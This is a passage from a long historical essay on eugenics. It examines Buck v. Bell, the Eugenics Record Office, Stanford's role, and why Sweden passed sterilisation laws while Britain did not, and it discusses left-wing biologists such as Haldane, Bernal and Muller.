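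When Congress was considering immigration quotas based on the 1890 census, the Johns Hopkins geneticist Herbert Jennings tested the policy using Laughlin's data. He calculated that a European-born population with the 1890 mix of national origins would have practically as many people in institutions as one with the 1910 mix, but Congress still adopted the 1890 quotas.

Laughlin had more direct influence on sterilisation. Courts had struck down several early state laws, so in 1922 he published a model law that he hoped would survive a challenge. The lawyer Aubrey Strode drew on it when he wrote Virginia's 1924 law.

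### Carrie Buck

Strode was working for Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded. In 1917 George Mallory had sued the colony after Priddy sterilised his wife. Priddy persuaded the jury that he had acted out of medical necessity, but, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, the case made him more careful. The new law entitled patients to notice, a guardian, a decision by the colony's board and a right of appeal. In September 1924 the board approved sixteen people for sterilisation. Priddy held back fifteen of the operations and arranged for a court to test the law on the remaining patient, Carrie Buck.

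Buck was 18 and had lived with foster parents since she was three. She said she had become pregnant because their nephew raped her. The foster parents treated the pregnancy as a sign of feeblemindedness and had her committed to the colony, where her mother Emma was already an inmate. They kept the baby, Vivian.

At the trial in November 1924, Strode called teachers, a nurse and other local people, only two of whom had met Buck. A social worker said that Vivian had a look that was "not quite normal". Arthur Estabrook, a researcher from the Record Office, had spent one day with the family. *Constitutional Faces* (Blackman, 2014) quotes his testimony that he had given the baby a test for six-month-olds and decided she was "below the average". Laughlin sent written evidence without meeting any of the three.

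Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, supported sterilisation and had sat on the colony's board. He called no witnesses. The legal historian Paul Lombardo wrote that an onlooker might have thought there were "two lawyers working for Dr. Priddy and none for Carrie Buck". In his brief to the Supreme Court, Whitehead argued that the operation violated Buck's bodily integrity and warned that the state might want to rid itself of citizens it considered undesirable. But he conceded that she was feebleminded, and his brief was less than half as long as Strode's.

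The Supreme Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one on 2 May 1927. Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of the most admired judges in the country, wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". DNALC's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (3)* reproduces his argument that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". The vaccination case he cited concerned a five-dollar fine. John Bell, Priddy's successor, sterilised Buck that October and released her a month later. He sterilised her younger sister Doris the following January.

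The court had the facts wrong. Vivian made the honour roll at her primary school in 1931, the year before she died aged eight. Historians have found evidence that neither Vivian nor Buck was mentally impaired, and Lombardo argued in 1985 that the foster family had sent Buck away to hide the rape. Buck married twice and read a great deal. WFAE quotes a 1980 interview in which a radio reporter asked her whether the operation had made her sad. She answered, "I wanted to have children."

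Buck had more formal protection than most people whom American states had sterilised before her. She had a guardian, a lawyer, a hearing and two appeals, but nearly everyone who was supposed to protect her wanted the law to stand. Strode had written these safeguards into the law mainly to help it survive court challenges, and they did.

### The number of operations, and Stanford's part in California

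American states sterilised 8,515 people between 1907 and 1927, and almost 28,000 in the ten years after the *Buck v. Bell* ruling, a yearly rate more than six times as high. Seven states passed their first sterilisation laws in that decade, and others rewrote theirs to match Virginia's. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* gives an eventual total of almost 70,000 people in 31 states, about 20,000 of them in California. vLex's *Buck v. Bell* (1927) includes a California court's lower national estimate of about 60,000. California therefore accounted for roughly 29% to 33% of the total. Virginia sterilised about 8,300 people.

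California had a sterilisation law by 1909, and Stanford University's president, David Starr Jordan, believed in eugenics. Jordan, an expert on fish, led Stanford from its opening in 1891 until 1913. He argued that wars ruined nations by killing their best young men before they could have children, and he chaired the American Breeders' Association's committee on eugenics, one of the first eugenic bodies in the country. Lewis Terman, a psychologist whom Stanford hired in 1910, produced the Stanford-Binet intelligence test and hoped testing would reduce the number of children born to feebleminded parents. Cockerell (2026), in *‘A hotbed of eugenics’*, calls Stanford under Jordan a nerve centre of eugenicist thought.

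Jordan later became a trustee of the Human Betterment Foundation, which the businessman E. S. Gosney set up in Pasadena in 1928 to publicise California's sterilisation programme. Gosney and Paul Popenoe, a former Stanford student, wrote a favourable report on 6,000 operations. The report is probably the source of the Californian figure that Wells and his co-authors quoted approvingly in *The Science of Life*.

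Still, officials in the state's hospitals chose the patients, and they might have done much the same without Stanford. The university certainly supplied respectability and a test that produced a number. Cockerell also connects Jordan's Stanford with the physicist William Shockley, who taught there decades later, and with Silicon Valley's current interest in selecting embryos. But the shared location does not by itself show that the later ideas came from the earlier ones.

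### Economists and fitness to work

Other economists besides Irving Fisher took up eugenics. In *Illiberal Reformers* (2016), the historian of economics Thomas Leonard argues that many leading economists of the Progressive Era, roughly 1890 to 1920, distrusted both free markets and ordinary voters, and wanted trained experts to manage society for the common good. Some thought experts should also decide who was fit to work.

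These reformers argued that workers they considered inferior, among them many immigrants, black people and disabled people, would accept very low pay. Better workers would then have to accept less too, and would have fewer children because they could not support them properly. A legal minimum wage would prevent this by making it unprofitable to employ the supposedly inferior workers. Some of these reformers saw the lost jobs as a benefit because the state could then identify whom to segregate or support, whereas economists today usually count job losses as a possible drawback of a minimum wage.

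Leonard's thesis fits Fisher well. BioEdge's *The dark past of progressive eugenics* (2025), a short summary of the book, quotes Fisher telling a conference in 1915 that eugenics was "the foremost plan of human redemption". It is less clear how much eugenics contributed to the labour laws. Many people supported a minimum wage simply because they wanted poor workers to earn more. Some economists welcomed the job losses, but that does not show that legislators did.

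As in Britain, belief in reform and expertise did not reliably lead people to eugenics. Encyclopedia Virginia notes that eugenic assumptions made most progressive reforms look futile. Unlike the eugenicists, Jennings, who had learned much from the progressive philosopher John Dewey, stressed how much surroundings could change a person. The journalist Walter Lippmann, another progressive, pointed out that army recruits' scores on intelligence tests rose with their years of schooling.

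Leonard also distinguishes scientists, who want to know what is true, from advocates, who want to win, and from experts, who use the authority of science while pursuing a policy. In a history thesis, *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics*, the medical geneticist Morgan (2024) applies this distinction to Davenport and concludes that he played all three parts, depending on what he wanted at the time. On this view, Davenport understood scientific method about as well as his critics did. An article he wrote on crime in 1928 supports this view. In it he accepted that heredity and environment probably both mattered in every case, but he spent the rest of the article on heredity.

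### The scientists who objected

Some of the harshest early criticism came from other eugenicists. In 1913 David Heron, who worked in Karl Pearson's laboratory in London, wrote that the American researchers had collected their data "with a decided bias" towards Mendelism, presented it carelessly and contradicted themselves. He feared that bad work would discredit eugenics. But Pearson's school had been arguing with the Mendelians for years, which gave the Americans an easy reason to dismiss him.

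Thomas Hunt Morgan, the most eminent American critic, at first kept his objections private. His experiments with fruit flies at Columbia University showed that genes lie on chromosomes. In January 1915 he resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association, complaining in a letter to his friend Davenport about "reckless statements" and unreliable work. He did not publish a full criticism until 1925, after Congress had passed the immigration quotas and Virginia had passed its sterilisation law. In a chapter on human heredity, added to a new edition of one of his books, he said that nobody could attribute feeblemindedness to a single gene without defining it better, and that the bad conditions in which "degenerate" families lived might have dragged down an average family too. He thought social reform might work faster than eugenics.

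One strong objection was mathematical, and it held even if feeblemindedness was a simple recessive trait. Let q be the proportion of copies of the gene that are the harmful version. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, about q² of them have two harmful copies and show the trait. If the state stops all of these people from having children, healthy carriers still pass on the harmful version, and its frequency after n generations is q/(1 + nq).

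If one person in 100 has the trait, q is 0.1, and 18 people in 100 are carriers. After ten generations the trait would still affect one person in 400, and reducing it to one in 10,000 would take ninety generations, or more than 2,000 years. In 1917 Reginald Punnett, who had been hopeful at the London congress in 1912, published an estimate of more than 8,000 years.

A eugenicist could still argue that sterilisation was worthwhile, because in the same example it would reduce the number of people affected by about 17 per cent in the first generation. The critics had a stronger argument against the assumption that one gene was responsible.

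Jennings published his first article against the immigration bill in December 1923. Ludmerer, in *Genetics and American Society*, finds that several geneticists were writing to one another about the bill that winter, but that it had caught them too unprepared to affect the outcome. Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins, took longer to criticise eugenics publicly. He had been enthusiastic about it, and had published seventeen articles on human heredity between 1908 and 1913. Late in 1927, months after the Supreme Court ruled against Buck, he wrote in *The American Mercury* that orthodox eugenicists were "going contrary to the best established facts of genetical science" when they taught that superior parents would have superior children.

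Allen attributes the critics' lack of influence to their small number before 1925 and to the fact that they mostly wrote private letters or articles for academic journals. The public therefore heard from Davenport and assumed that geneticists agreed with him. Morgan's thesis suggests that some critics may have thought private pressure would work better than a public fight, or may have worried about offending people who funded research. Either is possible, but neither private pressure nor discretion helped Carrie Buck, whose lawyer called no scientists to testify.

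The critics also agreed with more of eugenics than their language suggests. Jennings still thought its "better considered aims" might be desirable, and most geneticists objected to the movement's evidence and prejudice but still hoped to improve human heredity. A legislator could read them and conclude that the science needed more work, not that the state should stop sterilising people like Buck. The Genetics Society of America discussed a formal condemnation at its meetings in the 1930s but never issued one.

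### The Carnegie review of 1935

John Merriam, the president of the Carnegie Institution, heard the critics and could have acted. In 1923 he asked T. H. Morgan, Pearl and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor under Davenport. Allen reports that all of them called it mostly second- or third-rate, but Merriam kept funding it. In 1930 a visiting committee criticised the fieldworkers' subjective judgements, and the Institution funded the work for five more years before sending another committee.

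The 1935 committee was blunter, finding that researchers had made very little use of the records and that the Office was spending too much time and money on a "futile system" for indexing them. Allen's *Flaws in Eugenics Research* quotes the committee's view that only close friends could know whether a person had a sense of humour or held grudges, and that even eye colour was nearly worthless as evidence if an untrained observer had recorded it. Heron had seen most of these faults in 1913.

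Merriam had his answer twelve years earlier, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Davenport's position probably explains part of it. He directed the genetics department until he retired in June 1934, and closing the Office before then would have meant overruling the Institution's senior man in the field. Harriman's endowment also made the Office cheap to keep. And Merriam had asked about the quality of the research. A foundation can put up with wasting money on second-rate research for years if nobody there asks what legislators are doing with the results.

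The Columbia geneticist Leslie Dunn, who advised the Institution on the Office, had recently visited Germany. In July 1935 he wrote to Merriam that he had seen there the results of "reversing the order as between program and discovery". He meant that the German government had written incomplete knowledge into law and then closed off the means of correcting it. In *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam*, he also praised the Office's archives as pioneering work, but thought nothing else about it was unique.

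The Institution still took more than four years to close the Office. In 1936 the University of Heidelberg, by then under Nazi control, gave Laughlin an honorary degree, and he thanked the dean of medicine for the "high honor" in *Letter from Dr. Harry H. Laughlin to Dr. Carl Schneider*. Vannevar Bush, who succeeded Merriam, made Laughlin retire and shut the Office on 31 December 1939. In 2020 the Institution apologised for its part in eugenics, and its president wrote in *Statement on Eugenics Research* that there was "no excuse, then or now" (Isaacs, 2020). The states had stopped needing the Office long before it closed, and Virginia went on sterilising people until 1972.

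## Why Sweden passed sterilisation laws and Britain did not

In May 1934 Sweden passed a law that allowed doctors to sterilise some people without their consent. Four months earlier a British government committee had unanimously recommended a milder law that would have required consent, but ministers never acted on the recommendation. Both countries were parliamentary democracies with established Protestant churches and strong labour movements, and eugenics was respectable in both. Comparing Britain with Sweden is therefore a better way to work out what stopped a eugenic law than comparing Britain with Nazi Germany.

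### Sterilisation in the Swedish welfare state

Sweden's Social Democrats took office in 1932 and promised to turn the country into a *folkhem*, or "people's home", where the state would look after everyone. The birth rate was among the lowest in Europe. In *Crisis in the Population Question*, a bestseller published in late 1934, the social reformer Alva Myrdal and her husband Gunnar, an economist, used public alarm about this to argue for a welfare state. They said the state should encourage people to have more children by helping with housing, health care and school meals, rather than by restricting contraception.

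The Myrdals also thought that a society that helped pay for children had an interest in who had them. They rejected the idea that the upper classes had better heredity than workers. But they wanted to prevent births to people with severe hereditary disabilities and people they considered incapable of raising a child, and they were prepared to use compulsion. Their book came out too late to influence the 1934 law. But Gunnar then sat on the government's 1935 Population Commission, which proposed the broader law that parliament passed in 1941.

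Sweden's 1934 law covered people with mental illness or intellectual disability whom officials judged unable to understand the operation. The 1941 law extended sterilisation to people who could decide for themselves. It was voluntary in principle, but it still allowed doctors to operate without consent on people who could not make the decision. Doctors could give eugenic, social or medical reasons. The legislators ruled out physical force. Parties across parliament supported both laws, though for somewhat different reasons.

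Regeringen (2001), the Swedish government, reported to parliament that doctors had performed nearly 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, 93 per cent of them on women. Men made up about a third of the patients in the early 1940s, when eugenic reasons were most common, but only 1 per cent towards the end, when most patients were mothers whom doctors considered worn out by childbearing. Researchers estimated how much choice people had by reading more than 1,000 of the case files:

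| How the sterilisation came about | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The patient chose it freely | 31,000 | About half |
| The patient did not consent | Just under 6,000 | 9% |
| The patient applied or consented, but in circumstances close to compulsion | 15,000 | 24% |
| The file has signs of persuasion or pressure | Just over 6,000 | 10% |
| The researchers could not tell | Just over 4,000 | 7% |

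About 27,000 of the people sterilised in Sweden, or 43 per cent, faced some degree of compulsion or pressure. Sweden sterilised about as many people in total as the United States, which had more than twenty times the population. Even counting only those 27,000 cases, Sweden's rate was several times higher.

### How officials obtained consent

Officials usually got a signature by offering something the person badly needed, and the welfare state had given them more benefits to withhold. They told inmates of institutions that they could leave, and some pregnant women that they could have an abortion, if they agreed to be sterilised. The later compensation law also covered people who had been required to be sterilised before they could marry or receive maternity aid.

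The National Board of Medicine, which approved the operations, encouraged this. Its guidance left room for tactical persuasion and such conditions, although the law did not expressly allow them. In 1947 the parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints about officials, told parliament that sterilising people as they left institutions often broke the legal requirement of consent. Neither parliament nor the government changed anything in response. Sterilisations in institutions still fell sharply in the early 1950s, and the later inquiry thought the ombudsman's criticism and a 1950 press scandal about a home called Bodaborg might have contributed. Members of parliament, including the future prime minister Olof Palme, criticised the law in motions in 1955 and 1960, but the government did not appoint a committee to review it until 1972. Since 1976 the law has allowed sterilisation only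 at the person's own request.

Under the same law, some doctors routinely applied to sterilise their institution's inmates, while others hardly ever did. The researchers also found 22 files in which officials seemed to have cited being a *tattare*, a derogatory name for Swedish Travellers, as a reason for the operation. If those files were typical, the total would be 600 to 700 people, but Regeringen calls the estimate very uncertain. The researchers found no sign that officials had singled out the Sami or the Roma as groups.

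Most Swedes paid little attention to this history until August 1997, when the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about it in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. According to Forum för levande historia, a Swedish public agency, Zaremba attacked the Social Democrats' view of human beings and the idealised picture of the people's home, and the debate continued almost daily for six weeks. The health minister, Margot Wallström, called the sterilisations barbaric (Armstrong, 1997, *Thousands of women sterilised in Sweden without consent*), and the government set up an inquiry.

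From July 1999 sterilised people could claim 175,000 kronor, or about $21,250, if they had not consented in writing, had been minors or inmates at the time, or had agreed under improper pressure. The vice-chairman of the compensation board, Leif Persson, called the payment a "symbolic gesture" in the Deseret News article *Sweden pays sterilization victims* (1999). The government had expected 500 to 1,000 successful claims, but the board had approved 1,413 by the end of 2000. It turned down about 50 others because the claimants had died before it decided.

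Zaremba was right that the welfare state and sterilisation were connected, since the Myrdals explicitly linked them. But the conservative and farmers' parties also voted for the laws, and American states with little welfare provision passed theirs first. The welfare state better explains how Swedish officials obtained so many signatures than why parliament passed the laws.

### The British bill of 1931

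On 21 July 1931, Major A. G. Church, a Labour MP who worked with the Eugenics Society, asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill on voluntary sterilisation of "mental defectives", then the legal term for people with intellectual disabilities. Church said that each operation would need the agreement of the patient, a relative or guardian, the Board of Control (which supervised care for these patients) and a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates. On paper, this was much more protection than Swedes later had. But according to Hansard, the parliamentary record, he also told MPs that he personally saw the bill as "merely a first step" towards compulsory sterilisation of the unfit.

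Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and Labour MP, replied for the opponents. He called the bill "anti-working class legislation" and argued that poverty, bad nutrition, infection and poor midwifery caused much of what eugenicists blamed on heredity. He said the number of defectives seemed to be rising only because officials had become better at finding them. He pointed out that haemophilia ran in Europe's royal families and that no expert had proposed sterilising them. Morgan said that a request from someone with the mind of a ten-year-old was "valueless" as consent, and that a relative had no clear right to consent on that person's behalf.

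The House refused permission by 167 votes to 89. Labour was in government, and senior ministers such as Arthur Henderson and George Lansbury voted against the bill. But the vote did not split neatly along party lines, since Labour's Ellen Wilkinson and Charles Trevelyan voted for it, as did the Conservatives Anthony Eden and R. A. Butler. In 1936 a national conference of Labour women voted for voluntary sterilisation by a large majority. Supporters had their own class argument, that rich people could already pay a private surgeon for the operation while hospitals refused the poor.

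David Logan, a Catholic Labour MP from Liverpool, had helped Morgan to organise the vote against the bill. In a 1937 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Voluntary sterilisation*, he objected mainly on religious grounds, because he believed that God had made people to have children. Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation in an encyclical in December 1930, seven months before Church's bill. Logan also asked who would decide that someone was defective, and said that Parliament would do better to raise workers' standard of living.

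The barrister D. N. Pritt, another Labour MP, made the legal argument in the same debate. One member had just offered California as proof that patients could consent, because inmates there often asked how soon they could have the operation and leave. Pritt accepted that many people with mild disabilities could make a real decision, but he compared those in institutions to prisoners who make "voluntary" confessions under pressure. He said it was "an abuse of language" to call consent voluntary if a person gave it in order to get out. Ten years later, the Swedish ombudsman found almost exactly what Pritt had described.

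### The Brock Committee

After the defeat in 1931, the Eugenics Society concentrated on civil servants. In February 1932 a government spokesman told MPs that ministers could not decide on legislation without a full inquiry into mental deficiency, and promised a preliminary scientific investigation (Hansard, 1932). Sir Laurence Brock, a senior official who regularly supported the Eugenics Society, chaired the resulting committee, which he had helped to create. Its members included Ronald Fisher, who had advised the society on its own bill. The committee met 36 times and heard 60 witnesses.

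The committee recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation for people with mental disabilities or a history of mental disorder, people with serious hereditary physical disabilities, and people likely to pass on a mental disorder. Two doctors would have to recommend each operation, and the Minister of Health would have to approve it. The committee had also asked local authorities about 8,841 children of parents with intellectual disabilities. More than a fifth had died. Of the surviving children aged 7 to 13, about 40 per cent were backward or disabled, according to the MP Hugh Molson (Hansard, 1934). Nobody could separate the effects of heredity from those of upbringing using these figures, as Molson partly acknowledged. He cited another study, by Lionel Penrose and Douglas Turner, which attributed 29 per cent of cases to heredity alone, 9 per cent to environment alone and 62 per cent to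 both. In 1937 Molson's ally A. W. H. James told MPs that heredity had played a part in 91 per cent of cases, apparently by adding the 29 and 62 per cent together.

The health minister, Hilton Young, was sympathetic, and in January 1934 he asked James to persuade as many MPs as possible to support a motion in favour of the report. When the debate came, James had barely begun to speak when the House had to move on to other business at half past seven. He resumed at 10.59, a minute before the House normally stopped, and MPs never voted on the motion. In 1935 Young told a delegation of local authorities and mental hospitals that the report had won new supporters but had not weakened the old opposition. His successor, Kingsley Wood, said much the same in 1937, adding that there was no proof that mental deficiency was becoming more common, and that small groups of enthusiasts had pushed through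 some American laws for which there was no general demand.

British opponents prevented sterilisation, but the state still controlled who had children by detaining people under the Mental Deficiency Act, usually in institutions that kept men and women apart. Morgan wanted more segregation instead of sterilisation, and Logan also recommended institutions. Someone whom a Swedish doctor would have sterilised and sent home might have spent decades in a British institution.

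### Which causes fit the record

In *Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance*, Hansen and King (2001) tried to explain why eugenic ideas changed American law but not British law. They compared the British sterilisation campaign with the American campaign for immigration quotas, because both depended on a national legislature, whereas each American state set its own sterilisation policy. They concluded that ideas become policy when well-placed politicians believe the ideas will help them. Albert Johnson, who chaired the House immigration committee, had built his career on restricting immigration, and Harry Laughlin's research gave him scientific support. No British minister stood to gain much by promoting sterilisation, and doing so would have offended Catholics and part of the labour movement.

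The number of chances opponents had to block a law explains little here. The United States passed eugenic laws despite having two powerful chambers, a separately elected president and strong courts. A British government with a majority could pass nearly anything, and Sweden's government also faced few formal obstacles, but only Sweden passed a sterilisation law. Federalism gave American eugenicists dozens of legislatures to try, so they could lose in one state and win in another.

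Expert influence doesn't explain the difference either. Swedish doctors and officials had plenty of it, but so did British eugenicists, who ran an official inquiry and had the backing of the Royal Colleges of Physicians and Surgeons but got no law.

Organised labour opposed sterilisation in Britain and supported it in Sweden. Hansen and King attribute the British opposition to class. Most leading eugenicists were upper-class men, and many workers suspected them of waging a concealed class war. In Sweden the workers' own party proposed the law as part of a programme that also promised them better housing and health care. The Swedish laws still fell mainly on poor and vulnerable people. A strong labour movement is not a reliable safeguard, because its position can depend on who makes the proposal.

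Religion explains the difference better. Britain's Catholics were a small minority, but many of them voted Labour, so the Church and the labour movement could oppose sterilisation together. Sweden had very few Catholics, and its Lutheran state church organised no comparable resistance. American Catholics made up a larger share of the population than British Catholics, and the only justice to dissent in *Buck v. Bell*, Pierce Butler, was Catholic, but they did not stop the state sterilisation laws. Catholic opposition seems to have mattered most where a party could lose votes it needed by ignoring it.

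Hansen and King also give some weight to timing, because Nazi Germany's sterilisation law took effect a week before the Brock Committee reported and later helped to discredit the British campaign. The German example may have given British ministers another reason to wait, but the Commons had rejected Church's bill before the Nazis came to power. Nor did it deter Sweden, which passed both of its laws after the German one.

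Hart and Carr (2014), in *Sterilization and the British Conservative party*, blame the Eugenics Society's tactics. They argue that the Society was so unwilling to alienate Labour that it failed to connect sterilisation to Conservative concerns, including the economic depression. This is plausible because the October 1931 election reduced Labour to about fifty MPs and gave a Conservative-dominated coalition an enormous majority. After that, Labour and the Catholics could not have outvoted a determined government. They could only make ministers fear losing working-class Conservative voters, and a better campaign might have overcome that fear.

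Comparing two or three countries can't show which of these accounts is right. It can rule out simple claims, such as that a labour movement or a lack of expert support is enough to explain the outcome. But Britain had timid ministers, a badly run campaign and an alliance of Catholics and Labour all at once, and any one of these could explain why it passed no law. Adding more countries helps less than one might expect. All five Nordic countries were overwhelmingly Lutheran and passed sterilisation laws between 1929 and 1938, but they copied one another's legislation, so they are not five independent tests.

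The best evidence for Hansen and King's account is in the Ministry of Health's files, which show that Young, the minister, privately accepted the case for sterilisation and gave the strength of the opposition as his reason for delay. He had little reason to use public opinion as an excuse for a decision he preferred anyway, since he had already tried to find votes for the proposal.

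## Socialist biologists and the planned improvement of humanity, 1923–1939

While Hyacinth Morgan and other Labour MPs were fighting sterilisation in Parliament, some of the best-known scientists on the left hoped that a fairer society could one day improve human heredity properly. They considered the existing eugenics societies snobbish and often ignorant. Historians call this outlook reform eugenics. Its supporters rejected class and race prejudice but kept the aim of genetic improvement. The geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Hermann Muller both held a version of it, and both wrote short books about how science would change human life. Their fellow socialist J. D. Bernal, a physicist much less interested in heredity, also wrote such a book.

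### Haldane's *Daedalus*

In February 1923 Haldane, then a biochemist at Cambridge, read a paper called *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* to a student society known as the Heretics. He predicted that windmills would replace coal and that a new kind of alga would make food much more plentiful. He put his boldest prediction into an essay by an imaginary undergraduate living 150 years later. In it, two scientists produce the first child grown outside the womb in 1951. They remove an ovary, keep it alive in fluid for up to twenty years and fertilise the egg it releases each month. France soon produces 60,000 children a year this way, and by the undergraduate's time fewer than 30 per cent of English children are carried in the womb.

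Haldane called this ectogenesis. It separates reproduction from marriage, so a small number of selected men and women can be the parents of nearly everyone. The undergraduate reports that each generation is better than the last in everything from music to honesty. He adds that without ectogenesis civilisation would have collapsed, because the less desirable people were having the most children. Eugenicists had the same fear, and Haldane knew their arguments well, having sat on the founding council of the Oxford University Eugenics Society in 1913.

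In the same lecture, Haldane also mocked the eugenic official of the future as a mixture of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer", who would send people off to breed with partners picked by a "glorified medical board". Woodhouse's *Eugenics and the Left* takes this board for Haldane's own proposal, but he was mocking other people's plans as unoriginal and ignorant of human nature. It is hard to tell how far he agreed with his undergraduate, who is partly a joke. But he ridiculed only the official who interferes with people's love lives, not the selection of ancestors.

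### Bernal's redesigned bodies

Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) is stranger than *Daedalus*. He expected people to leave Earth and live in hollow spheres about ten miles across, built from asteroid material. After 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, he thought, a person would have an operation to move the brain into a cylinder, where machines would keep it alive and supply it with new senses and limbs. Surgeons could later connect several brains so that they thought together.

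Of the three men, Bernal had the most radical vision of the future and saw the least need for eugenics, which he thought was too modest. He thought eugenicists might eventually give everyone health, beauty and a long life, but that this would not change the species. Altering the hereditary material, which he called Haldane's favourite method, might produce as much variety as dogs have, but it would be slow, and the limits of flesh and blood would remain. Surgery could transform people who were already alive, so nobody needed to decide who should have children.

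He still divided humanity into a higher and a lower kind. He thought that many people would refuse the operation and that the species might split in two. The scientists could then move into space and leave Earth as a "human zoo", managed so cleverly that the people in it would not notice. Those people would therefore have no say in the arrangement, though he suggested that it should please both sides. He also thought that in a state like the Soviet Union the scientific institutions might gradually become the government.

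### Muller's donors and the letter to Stalin

Muller, an American who had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, had a more practical plan. In *Out of the Night* (1935), which grew out of a talk he had first given as a student in 1910, he proposed that women volunteer to conceive by artificial insemination with sperm from outstanding men. As Woodhouse explains, laboratories would store the sperm for twenty years after a donor's death, to give people time to judge his achievements. A husband and wife would love and raise the child as their own. Muller named Lenin, Newton, Pasteur and Beethoven among his examples, and thought that most people could have the inborn quality of such men within a century or two.

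Going by Galton's figures for height, an average woman and a man six inches taller than average would typically have children about two inches taller than average. Repeating this over several generations could move the average a long way, as livestock breeders knew. But Muller had no comparable figure for intelligence or kindness. He also argued that capitalism hid people's real abilities, because wealth or poverty could determine how well they did regardless of talent. By his own argument, he could not know whose children would inherit what until every child had similar opportunities, and Lenin and Newton had not grown up in a society like that.

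The plan could also have spread harmful recessive genes, a weakness that Muller, an expert on mutation, was well placed to see. A man who carries one copy of such a gene passes it to about half his children, so if he had 10,000 children, about 5,000 of them would be carriers.

The figure of 10,000 comes from the Soviet geneticist Alexander Serebrovskii, who had published a similar scheme in 1929. Krementsov's *Resonance*, a history of the Soviet debate, describes him as a Marxist who regarded a country's genes as part of its capital, like its wheat and cattle. He suggested that the Soviet Union could fulfil its Five-Year Plan in half the time if it rid the population of hereditary diseases. Willing women would conceive with "recommended sperm", and one talented man could father 1,000 or even 10,000 children. In 1930 the neurologist Sergei Davidenkov drafted a plan to examine everyone in the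 cities and sort them into higher and lower eugenic categories. The plan would use money and instruction to persuade people in the lowest category to accept sterilisation, which he described as voluntary.

Davidenkov's plan never appeared in print. The newspaper *Izvestiia* had published a long satirical poem about Serebrovskii's scheme in June 1930, and a society of Marxist doctors called his ideas a "psychotic delusion". The Russian Eugenics Society closed the same year, when its president chose not to submit its papers to the security services for inspection. Krementsov argues that the party was taking control of all scientific societies and had not singled out eugenics. Serebrovskii had also claimed that experts on heredity should help direct the Five-Year Plan, at a time when Stalin was taking such decisions away from experts.

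Muller moved to Leningrad in 1933 and then to Moscow, where Solomon Levit, who had worked in his Texas laboratory, ran an institute of medical genetics. In May 1936 Muller sent Stalin a copy of *Out of the Night* and a letter urging him to begin a programme of insemination. He wrote that "true eugenics can only be a product of socialism" and contrasted his plan with the Nazis' doctrine of race purity. It was a bad time to make the proposal, because Stalin's government banned abortion that year and the Great Terror began in the summer.

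Early in 1937 Muller heard that Stalin had read the book and rejected its ideas, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Leaving the USSR*. His friend Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, advised him to go. Muller feared that leaving would harm his colleagues, so he first spent eight weeks in Spain, working with a blood transfusion unit on the Republican side in the civil war. He left the Soviet Union for good later that year. The authorities closed Levit's institute and shot him in 1938, and Vavilov starved to death in prison in 1943.

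The letter was at most one cause of this. Levit's enemies accused him of links with the political opposition and of "fascist science", because the Nazis also used genetics. Stalin stopped Muller's programme, but he showed no concern for the freedom of the women who would have taken part, and his ban on abortion took away some of their freedom. The Soviet scientists who cared most about personal liberty were the older eugenicists. Most of them had opposed compulsory sterilisation in the 1920s, partly because they did not want the state to have that power.

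### The statement of 1939

The International Genetics Congress was due to meet in Moscow in 1937. The Soviet government postponed it, and the organisers moved it to Edinburgh, where it opened in late August 1939. More than forty Soviet geneticists had planned to speak, but their government let none of them travel. The delegates elected a new president to replace Vavilov, and when war seemed certain, European delegates began to leave. Time's *When Gene Meets Gene* reported that only Gunnar Dahlberg of Sweden refused to go home.

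The organisers had turned down a joint meeting with the Eugenics Society and kept eugenics off the programme. But shortly before the congress, an American news agency cabled to ask how the world's population could be improved genetically. Muller wrote a reply of nearly 1,300 words and asked colleagues to sign it, without putting it to the congress for discussion. *Nature* published it as "Social Biology and Population Improvement" on 16 September, two weeks into the war. The 23 signatories included Haldane, Julian Huxley, the biochemist Joseph Needham and the zoologist Lancelot Hogben.

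They argued first that nobody could compare people's inborn worth while some grew up with far greater advantages than others. They rejected the idea that any nation, class or race had a monopoly of good genes, and wanted a world federation to remove the causes of war and exploitation. Parents would need economic security, and women would need support so that having children did not shut them out of work and public life. They also wanted everyone to have access to contraception, voluntary sterilisation and, as a last resort, abortion. Muller added a passage explaining why children do not biologically inherit the benefits of their parents' better upbringing. He hoped this would help his Soviet colleagues, whose rival Trofim Lysenko was teaching the opposite with the party's support.

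The signatories wanted to follow these reforms with what they called conscious guidance of selection. They wanted to improve the genes that contribute to health, intelligence and "fellow-feeling", and they thought that in a fairly small number of generations the average person could come close to the best people then alive, and everyone could regard genius as a birthright. They insisted that any control over parentage must be voluntary. But they also hoped that people would see having the best possible children as an honour and a privilege, "if not a duty", which would put some pressure on anyone who preferred ordinary ones.

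There is a good case for putting the reforms first. Economic security and an end to race prejudice are worth having whatever anyone later learns about genes, so if the genetic part failed, nobody would have lost much. American eugenicists had done the opposite when they helped to pass laws before they had reliable evidence. But putting reforms first still leaves some dangers. In an unequal society, a person who does badly can blame poverty or a bad school. If everyone had the same opportunities, many people would take the remaining differences as proof of bad heredity, and those at the bottom might find it harder to defend themselves. The signatories were also confident about which temperaments to encourage, even though they expected to need several more steps before they could compare people.

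### Haldane as a test of Diane Paul's argument

In "Eugenics and the Left" (1984), the historian Diane Paul argued that Haldane and other left-wing critics objected to eugenics that served the existing social order, not to eugenics itself. These critics thought eugenicists who ignored poverty could not tell who had good genes. In *Revisiting Eugenics and the Left* (2013), McOuat credits Paul with debunking the myth that eugenics belonged to the political right.

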